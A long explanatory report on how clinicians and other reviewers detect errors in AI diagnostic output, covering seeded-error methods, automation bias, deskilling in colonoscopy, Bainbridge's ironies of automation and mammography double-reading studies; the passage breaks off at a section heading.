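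The formula treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In Poitiers, 8 of the software's 486 "clear" verdicts on minor head injuries were wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false objection rate of 3% would find about 5 of the 8 missed bleeds and raise about 14 false alarms. The number of wrong answers would more than double, but many hospitals would probably accept 14 false alarms to find 5 bleeds. If the same reviewer checked the software's 84 flags, 37 of which were false, the number of wrong answers would fall from 37 to about 16, but one or two of those would be real bleeds that the software had found and the reviewer had dismissed. A real reviewer would also have different rates for flags and for clear verdicts, and a study that reports only one overall catch rate omits these separate rates, which hospitals most need to know.

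Review also takes time. Lijo's break-even calculation assumed that a full check finds every error, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that allows for errors left after review. Review is worthwhile if it reduces the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. The reviewer in the example prevents about 7 of the 40 errors in every 1,000 outputs, or one for every 139 outputs reviewed, so the loss from one error would have to exceed the cost of 139 reviews.

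### Planting errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate most directly with seeded errors, which they plant in the outputs being checked. They then know exactly which outputs are wrong and can compare different kinds of error. For example, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

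Planting a convincing error can be difficult. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, first told a language model to state a falsehood. It refused, and sometimes explained why, which gave the error away. They now let the model reply normally and use code to insert the error afterwards. They base the errors on omissions and unsupported additions, which are both common in machine-written summaries. Even so, a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own errors, and the measured catch rate would then differ from the rate in real use.

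A test also needs correct outputs, preferably including some that look suspicious. Peh and colleagues warn that scoring only the caught errors rewards reviewers for being suspicious, so they recommend placing true but surprising statements next to the false ones. The test must also contain enough errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so they could be either poor or excellent.

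### Making the AI get worse

Schlicker and colleagues instead made the AI less reliable over four blocks of ten heart sounds, which lets researchers see whether people lose trust in the AI and stop following it. Seeding errors at a constant rate can't show whether people notice when an AI starts to malfunction, because its reliability doesn't change.

The design is much less suited to measuring a catch rate. The first block contained a single AI error, on the same recording for every participant, so the result could depend heavily on how hard that recording was to classify. The last block contained no correct AI verdicts, so the false objection rate could not be measured, and a participant who had started rejecting every verdict would have had a perfect catch rate.

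The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. In the last block, the researchers showed a picture of one heart sound while playing another, to give participants an extra sign that the system was broken. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the result came from this mismatch and how much from the AI's errors.

### Showing the AI's answer before or after

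A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI verdict may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can't tell which happened in a particular case if the doctor saw the AI's answer first. They can have the doctor record an answer before seeing the AI's, which lets them compare the two and also gives them an unaided baseline, a measure of how well the same people do without AI.

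Giving an answer before seeing the AI's verdict changes the task, because the doctor has now worked through the case and may want to defend their answer. The results may not apply to a clinic where the verdict is already on the screen. To address this, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to answer first and half to see the AI's verdict first. Their baseline still came from people who had seen the AI's verdicts on earlier recordings, and who became less confident in their own first answers as the experiment went on. Benk and Miller avoided this by using a separate group that never saw any AI output, although a comparison between groups can't show which individuals changed their minds.

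### Counting changes of mind

If reviewers answer both before and after seeing the AI's verdict, researchers can count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These counts reflect the AI's effect on the final decision more closely than a catch rate does. They don't include errors that the reviewer and the AI shared from the start, which get through without the reviewer changing their answer.

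*EduPanel* reports two percentages that are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The "misdirection rate" of 17% when the AI was wrong is a share of the ratings that experts revised, while the "constructive-adoption rate" of 16% when it was right is a share of all ratings. The similar figures therefore don't mean that the AI did about as much harm as good. The experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings on planted errors, so about 11 ratings, or 4% of the 312, were misdirected. The low number of revisions isn't necessarily a sign of poor oversight, since an expert who already had the right score had no reason to change it.

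The balance between the two kinds of change also depends on how often the AI was wrong in the study. Suppose reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one in 20% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and correct a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it is right. In a study with 500 wrong outputs and 500 right ones, they would spoil 100 answers and correct 50, so the AI would look harmful. In a clinic with 40 wrong outputs and 960 right ones, the same reviewers would spoil 8 answers and correct 96, so the AI would look helpful.

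### What happens when errors are too frequent?

Adjusting for the AI's real error rate may not solve this problem, because research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease.

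Trained radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped extra cases into a practice's routine mammography work, raising the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory test where cancer was common. These studies tested finding targets in images, not checking an AI, but someone reviewing an AI that is right 99% of the time is also looking for a rare target.

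A catch rate from a study in which the AI is wrong a third or half of the time therefore probably overstates the rate in normal use, where errors are rarer. How this rarity affects the number of errors left after review is less clear. If it makes reviewers demand more evidence before objecting, they will also make fewer false objections, which could leave fewer errors overall when the AI is very accurate. If it makes them look less carefully, they will catch fewer errors without making fewer false objections.

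Other differences between the laboratory and the clinic can also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that non-experts in a simulated medical task may not weigh false positives and false negatives as physicians would, which could affect their response bias. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that the operator of a live ultrasound examination chooses the images that the AI receives. An experiment with images chosen in advance would not capture errors caused by the operator's choice.

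Planting errors in everyday work would give the most realistic catch rate, but someone would have to remove them before they could affect a patient. If reviewers learn about the planted errors afterwards, they may also come to think errors are more common than they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) makes a similar point about people who label images of blood cells, whose sense of how common a rare cell is can depend on the test images they get feedback on. In the mammography experiment, the extra cases were rare enough that no radiologist reported recognising one. But when planted errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough results. At one per 100 outputs, a reviewer would have to check 5,000 outputs to encounter 50 planted errors.

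## Must a checker be able to do the task?

A hospital that wants people only to check an AI's output has to decide who is qualified to check it. If checkers must be able to read a scan unaided, the hospital still needs radiologists and has to keep them in practice at a job they no longer do. If not, radiographers or specially trained reviewers could take over some of the checking.

A similar question arose in aviation in the 1970s, as on-board computers took over more of the flying and pilots spent more time watching instruments. Researchers began to test whether people notice a fault sooner when doing a task or when watching a machine do it.

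### Doing compared with watching

In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in very poor visibility. Sometimes the autopilot did all the steering, and sometimes the pilot steered the sideways axis, the vertical axis, or both. Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, *Is Something Wrong?*, reports that the pilots noticed a failure faster when the autopilot was controlling the axis that failed. They missed some failures on axes they were steering themselves, but none on an automated axis. The pilots also had less work to do when they were watching an axis than when they were steering it.

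Other experiments had the opposite result. In an earlier one by Laurence Young, people who watched someone else steer took two to five times as long to notice a change as people who were steering. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tried to find out why the results conflicted. Five student pilots used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students had to squeeze a trigger when they noticed.

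The five students reacted faster when they were steering than when they were watching, but they didn't catch more of the changes. When they had no other task to do, they caught an average of about 48% within six seconds when steering and 69% when watching. Their false alarm rates were similar, at 12% and 14%. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) describes a larger experiment, in which 18 people were both faster and more accurate when they controlled the cursor.

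In these experiments the fault was in the aircraft or the cursor, not in the autopilot's judgement, so none of them closely resembles checking diagnostic software. An experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996), which Gawron also summarises, comes closer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while also looking out for engine malfunctions, either by themselves or by monitoring an automated system that did it for them. They detected 70% of the malfunctions by themselves and less than 40% when monitoring the automation. Their task was to notice that something was wrong, which is roughly what a radiologist does when looking for a bleed. In another of the group's experiments, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

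### When does doing the task help?

The engineer William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both sets of results could be right. Doing a task helps people notice failures if it gives them cues that directly reveal a failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise it takes attention away from looking for failures. A pilot landing an aircraft in gusty wind has little attention to spare. Someone using a stick to keep a cursor on a target has more, and may notice when the cursor starts to respond differently.

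Gawron finds this explanation very plausible, but Rouse called it a conjecture, made after seeing the results. Direct tests give it mixed support. When Wickens and Kessel gave their five students a second steering task, detection got worse by about the same amount whether the students were steering or watching, so the extra work didn't cancel the advantage in speed. In a later experiment by the same researchers, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting changes while watching, but a second steering task did not. While they were steering, the second steering task impaired detection more than arithmetic did. Watching a machine therefore takes mental effort, and other tasks that require thought may be particularly likely to disrupt it.

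It is also unclear which cues help. Detection didn't get worse when Wickens and Kessel replaced the stick with one that offered no resistance, although they had thought that people who were steering could feel the change through their hands.

Doing a task can even hide a failure. If someone quickly adjusts their steering to compensate for a change, the cursor stays on target and the screen looks normal. An autopilot that doesn't adapt lets the error show. This may partly explain why Ephrath and Curry's pilots missed failures only on the axes they were steering.

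In diagnosis, a reviewer who reads the scan independently has an answer to compare with the AI's, which is a much more direct cue than the feel of a control stick. Independent reading also takes attention, so by Rouse's reasoning, doing it for every scan should help a reviewer who has time to do it properly but could backfire for one who doesn't, like the participants in the grading workshops who tried to regrade everything.

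People may be better at watching a task if they have done it themselves. Kessel and Wickens found that people who had first practised steering were better at noticing changes when they later watched the autopilot, and that they relied on different visual cues from people who had never steered. Practice at watching didn't improve steering. If diagnosis works the same way, a doctor who has read thousands of scans will be a better checker than someone who has only ever checked, and years of checking would not teach anyone to read scans. The study is weak evidence for that conclusion because it tested only eighteen people following a target on a screen, but the conclusion matters for how hospitals would train the next generation of checkers.

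### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the human monitor of an automated system "has been given an impossible task." The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where computers controlled a process and a human operator checked that they were working properly. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. The computer makes decisions faster, takes more factors into account and applies more precise criteria, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. At most, the operator can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the operator when the two disagree.

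She also wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

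Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. Telling an operator to call a supervisor when something looks wrong may not help, since the supervisor may be out of practice too.

Much of this is less of a problem for diagnosis, because a scan doesn't change while someone studies it. A plant operator who has to take over needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A radiologist who has doubts can go back through the slices, look up last year's scan or ask a colleague. Bainbridge ended by noting that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Hospitals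 can lose this advantage by giving reviewers too little time, and some diagnosis happens live. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel, and a missed growth soon passes out of view.

The problem of attention is harder to dismiss, because wrong "clear" verdicts can be as rare as they were for minor head injuries in Poitiers. The job is still dull, although Bainbridge's half-hour limit may not apply because a radiologist moves from scan to scan and sets the pace.

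Bainbridge's question about whose decision to accept does not depend on time, so it applies fully to diagnosis. For example, suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of scans and a radiologist for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 14% of scans, with the AI right on 9.5% of all scans and the radiologist right on the other 4.5%. A radiologist who always insisted on their own answer would lower the final accuracy from 95% to 90%, so they would do better to accept every AI answer.

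However, the radiologist would still be right about almost a third of the disagreements. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would get 99.5% of the scans right. Checking the machine is therefore still possible even though it is better on average. With only two possible answers, overriding the AI improves accuracy as long as more than half of the overrides are right. The radiologist needs a way to tell good overrides from bad, and a general feeling of confidence may not be reliable enough.

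A bounded check can provide this. A radiologist who sees that a highlighted spot is calcium has a good reason to reject the flag, even if the software is generally better at finding blood. But Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer can work out what the readings should be, it should also be able to monitor them. Similarly, a hospital could use software to find reports that contradict themselves about left and right, or measurements that can't be correct. As it automates more of these checks, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones nobody has found a quick test for. Bounded checks make the human's task possible where they exist, but automation could leave people with the errors Bainbridge was worried about.

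In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan can also show whether the reviewer or the software was right, without relying on the judgement of either. The result often comes too late to help the patient, but hospitals can learn from it which kinds of override tend to be correct, and reviewers can use that knowledge in later cases.

### How much does a checker need to know?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the proposal about effective overseers that came up earlier in the discussion of the power to correct errors. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if they meet four conditions:

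- **Causal power:** They can change what the system does or what happens as a result. Someone whose stop button is broken can't.
- **Epistemic access:** They have sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risks are and what would reduce them.
- **Self-control:** They can decide what to do and then do it. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander takes this away.
- **Fitting intentions:** They want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions might use the role to make the outcome worse.

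Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a hospital can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing an error the reviewer had no means of recognising.

Being able to do the AI's task is not one of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition, although they think an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. Competence helps people meet the conditions, especially the one about knowledge. In their example, physicians with a lot of experience in diagnosing a disease are more likely to know when a system's diagnosis is wrong.

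But an overseer might also learn what they need without expertise, from a system that explains its outputs or from training with examples of its errors. So the overseer could be the other kind that Faas and colleagues mention, who is trained to detect AI failures but isn't an expert in the subject. Such a person might know, for instance, that a particular tool often mistakes calcium for blood, or that it is less accurate when the patient has moved.

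Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because it varies between settings. An overseer can be ignorant of some things as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. This makes the definition flexible, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether a radiographer is qualified.

The answer probably depends on the kind of error. Rejecting a false alarm takes only part of a radiologist's skill, and a list of the software's typical mistakes would help. But anyone who can search a whole scan and find a missed bleed can do the software's task. A non-expert who knew that the software tends to miss small bleeds would know which scans to worry about, but not whether a particular scan contains one. They could pass the doubtful scans to a radiologist, which might be useful, but then the radiologist would be detecting the error.

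### Can beginners catch an AI's mistakes?

Experiments with beginners give some idea of how much a little training can achieve. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with medical students at a large teaching hospital in China who had no experience of radiological diagnosis. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop covering ten cases, the students examined 30 chest scans, each showing a nodule (a small growth in the lung), and judged whether the nodule was cancerous. Laboratory examination after surgery or, for harmless nodules, three years of follow-up without significant change had shown that half were cancerous. The AI outlined each nodule, gave measurements and estimated the probability of cancer. If a probability above 50% counts as a verdict of cancer, the AI classified 25 of the 30 nodules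 correctly.

The first experiment divided 336 students into four equal groups, which differed in whether they saw the AI's output during the workshop, during the test, or both.

| AI in workshop | AI in test | Students' accuracy | Disagreed with AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | | |
| Yes | No | 71% | | |
| No | Yes | 75% | 67% | 23% |
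| Yes | Yes | 81% | 65% | 16% |

After less than an hour and a half of teaching, students who had the AI's output during the test rejected about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts, compared with the half they would have rejected by answering at random. They also rejected many correct verdicts, and because the AI was usually right, these mistakes outnumbered the errors they caught. They would have scored 83% by accepting every verdict, which is better than either group did. The catch rates also come from the same five scans for every student, so a different set of AI errors could have given quite different results.

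The workshop with AI improved the students' judgement of its output. It reduced false objections from 23% to 16% without making students noticeably more willing to accept wrong verdicts. In signal detection terms, they became more sensitive to errors, not just more trusting. This is encouraging for training overseers, but the workshop taught students to diagnose with the AI's help rather than to look for its failures, so it doesn't show that people can learn to spot errors without learning the task.

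Students who saw the AI's output only during the test made far fewer false diagnoses of cancer than those who never saw it, but the share of cancers they identified fell by nine percentage points. Overall accuracy did not show this drop, which could matter to patients. Students who had the output in both the workshop and the test also made fewer false diagnoses, and they seemed to find slightly more of the cancers, although the evidence that they found more was weak.

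### Can people learn from an AI they are supposed to check?

If working with an AI teaches people to do the task, it could ease the shortage of qualified checkers. In a second experiment with 240 other students, He and colleagues gave one group the AI's output for the first 15 scans and then took it away. On the last 15, this group was right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who worked without AI throughout. A group that saw only the AI's outlines and probabilities during the workshop, and had no AI in the test, scored 82%.

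He and colleagues think the students learned because they had to combine the AI's output with what they saw on the scan to reach their own diagnosis. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, or what would have happened if the students had only been asked to approve the AI's verdicts.

An older experiment with maritime students, which Gawron describes, suggests that it matters how much of the work people do themselves. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 students one of two systems for diagnosing faults. One required them to enter readings from the affected equipment, and the other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions. When the students then worked without either system, those who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured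 way.

Learning from an AI could also make second opinions less useful, if everyone learned to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues tested this by combining the students' answers into imaginary panels of three that decided by majority vote. On the unaided scans, panels of students who had used AI in the first half of the test were right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for panels of students who hadn't. The errors of students who had used AI also overlapped less. Seeing AI output only in the workshop made individuals more accurate but did not reduce the overlap in the same way, so the benefit may depend on how people use the AI.

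### Do experienced doctors lose their skills?

Beginners are still learning and have little skill to lose. The evidence on experienced doctors comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). A higher rate means fewer cancers later.

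Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

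The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and the software was on for only about half of their procedures in the later period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without help. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. If so, the doctors lost some of their vigilance rather than their ability.

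The AI may also not have caused the fall. Nobody randomised the "before" and "after" periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain it. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the examinations took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the difference could be seasonal.

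Even with the software on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Such software has raised detection in many trials, so the lower rate could be a sign that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of those trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

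The consequences for patients are unclear too. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial change.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

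| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so the doctors had not lost skill or clearly learned anything lasting.

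This doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would be a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

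Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the Polish result reflects a lapse in attention when the usual help is missing, it could disappear once doctors get used to working without AI again. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a drop in detection limited to those polyps.

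Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the result is hard to interpret, because three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice.

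The doctors in these studies were still doing the task themselves. They steered the camera and looked for growths, and the software only drew their attention to possible ones. A radiologist who spent years approving an AI's reports would get much less practice, so the reassuring results may not apply. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take control for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. A hospital could do something similar by having its checkers read a share of scans without AI. This would take up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save, but it would keep the checkers in practice and show whether they could still do the task.

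## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI output?

In experiments where researchers knew which outputs were wrong, clinicians caught from a fifth of the errors to all of them. The lowest rate comes from inexperienced radiologists who were shown the wrong score for a mammogram, and the highest from pathologists whose AI had reportedly mislabeled just three slides as cancer. The rates differ partly because some errors were harder to see, and partly because researchers differed in how they chose the errors and counted how many were caught.

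### An AI that stopped being right

In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, an AI labelled recordings as normal or abnormal, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

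Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In most blocks, accuracy can't be used as the catch rate because it also includes correct AI verdicts that participants accepted. In the last block, every AI verdict was wrong and only two answers were possible, so participants were right only when they disagreed with the AI. Their catch rate in that block was therefore also 58.3%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

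The first block roughly shows how often participants rejected correct verdicts. The AI was right about nine of the ten recordings, while participants were right about 8.1 on average. If none of them caught the AI's single error, they rejected nearly 10% of its correct verdicts. If all of them caught it, they rejected about 21%. So they weren't choosing at random, but they were far from reliable checkers even when the AI was working well.

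Half of the participants judged first, recording their own answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them from the AI's mistakes. But in the last block, those who judged first ended up with 52.1% of the answers right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict first. With only 24 people in each group, the difference is uncertain. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Across all 40 recordings, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experiment is decent evidence that judging first didn't help much here, but weak evidence that it does harm.

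Surprisingly, judging first didn't help, even though it gave people an independent answer to compare with the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Across both groups, average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. The advertised accuracy of 96% may have made the AI seem more credible than their own hearing.

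Few participants noticed the decline, and judging first made no clear difference here either. When asked directly, 18 participants reported noticing it, of whom 8 had judged first and 10 had not.

The mismatch between sound and picture in the last block probably doesn't explain the low catch rate on its own. It could have confused people regardless of what the AI did, but those who judged first saw the same mismatched picture when they gave their unaided answers, and the accuracy of those answers didn't fall significantly.

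A real malfunction could be harder to notice than this one if it were slight or intermittent, or easier, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and look at other results. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but their sample had just 11 experienced physicians, spread across several specialties, so they could easily have missed one.

### Does experience protect radiologists?

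An earlier experiment did find an effect of experience. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

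The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but when it was right, they did hardly any better. Experience seems to have made them less dependent on the AI, which a hospital would have missed if it had only measured their accuracy with correct suggestions. But even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

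These percentages may understate how many errors the radiologists noticed. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion, choose another wrong category, and still be scored as incorrect. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, rejecting a wrong verdict always gave the right answer.

The drop from about 80% to 20% also doesn't measure how much harm the AI did, because it compares different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. To measure the harm, you would have to know how the same radiologists graded the same 12 mammograms without the AI.

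*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which was presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure, rather than a special deference to machines.

### Are false findings easier to catch than missed ones?

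You would expect doctors to catch more of an AI's false findings than its missed ones, because a false finding gives them a spot to check. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it had marked something suspicious.

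| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers found the cancers the AI had missed | 71% | 39% |
| Readers cleared the normal mammograms the AI had marked | 21% | 39% |

Readers using the AI caught its missed cancers and its false marks equally often. Compared with reading without the AI, however, they found far fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked and were better at clearing the mammograms it had wrongly marked.

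AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as saying that "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions", which is why they concluded that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, went further and was too generous in writing that the readers had handled false marks well, because they still failed to clear 61% of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked. That result looks good only compared with the 79% they failed to clear without AI, which suggests that these mammograms looked unusually suspicious to begin with.

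The readers' improvement with false marks is also surprising, because false marks should lead to more false alarms if people tend to accept a machine's output. The readers may have been more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and cleared more normal mammograms. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading order.

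The scores on the marks may also have reassured readers. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader might reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that the spot was probably harmless. In that case, the AI's "error" came mostly from where the researchers set the display threshold, and readers who ignored the mark were acting in line with its score.

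Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI, down from 0.47 without it, on the cancers that the AI had missed. This is consistent with a less careful search. But a 6% drop is small next to the fall in detection from 71% to 39%, so much of that fall may have come from how readers judged what they saw.

### What second readers correct

A larger study put radiologists more explicitly in the role of checkers. Many screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists, had marked anything suspicious. The second readers could accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones. The researchers scored each breast separately,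 which gave 1,760 decisions.

| First reader's result | Number | Second reader reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Marked a false finding | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The top two rows give catch rates and the bottom two give false objection rates. These results combine human and AI first readers, so they measure how well radiologists check a first reader's work in general, not an AI's specifically. The study's numbers also aren't fully consistent. For example, this table implies that the two readers agreed on 84% of breasts, but the paper reports 86.6%.

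The second readers caught more of the false findings than of the missed cancers. They were also slightly less likely to object to a correct mark than to a correct "clear", so greater suspicion of marks alone doesn't explain the difference. In signal detection terms, *d′* was about 1.7 for breasts with marks and 1.3 for breasts without. However, the 52 misses involved at most 23 different cancers, and a few unusually hard ones could account for the difference.

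For patients with cancer, false objections cancelled most of the benefit of checking. The second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, a net gain of seven. Those 13 were only 4% of the cancers the first reader had found, but the found cancers outnumbered the missed ones six to one. Checking helped much more with healthy breasts, where it removed 193 false findings and added 55.

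The radiologists showed no sign of deferring to the AI more than to each other. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI, rather than a radiologist, had read first. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the second readers' greater willingness to reject the AI's false findings. They had shown the second readers a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, which may have helped.

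Some false findings were much easier to reject than others. When the AI marked large, harmless calcium deposits, the second readers corrected it 63% of the time (29 of 46), compared with 46% for tiny deposits (81 of 177) and 21% for benign masses (9 of 42). All of these marks showed the reader where to look. A large calcium deposit is recognisable once you look at it, but a benign mass can look a lot like a cancer, so knowing its location isn't enough to rule cancer out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

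### Cancers missed under the microscope

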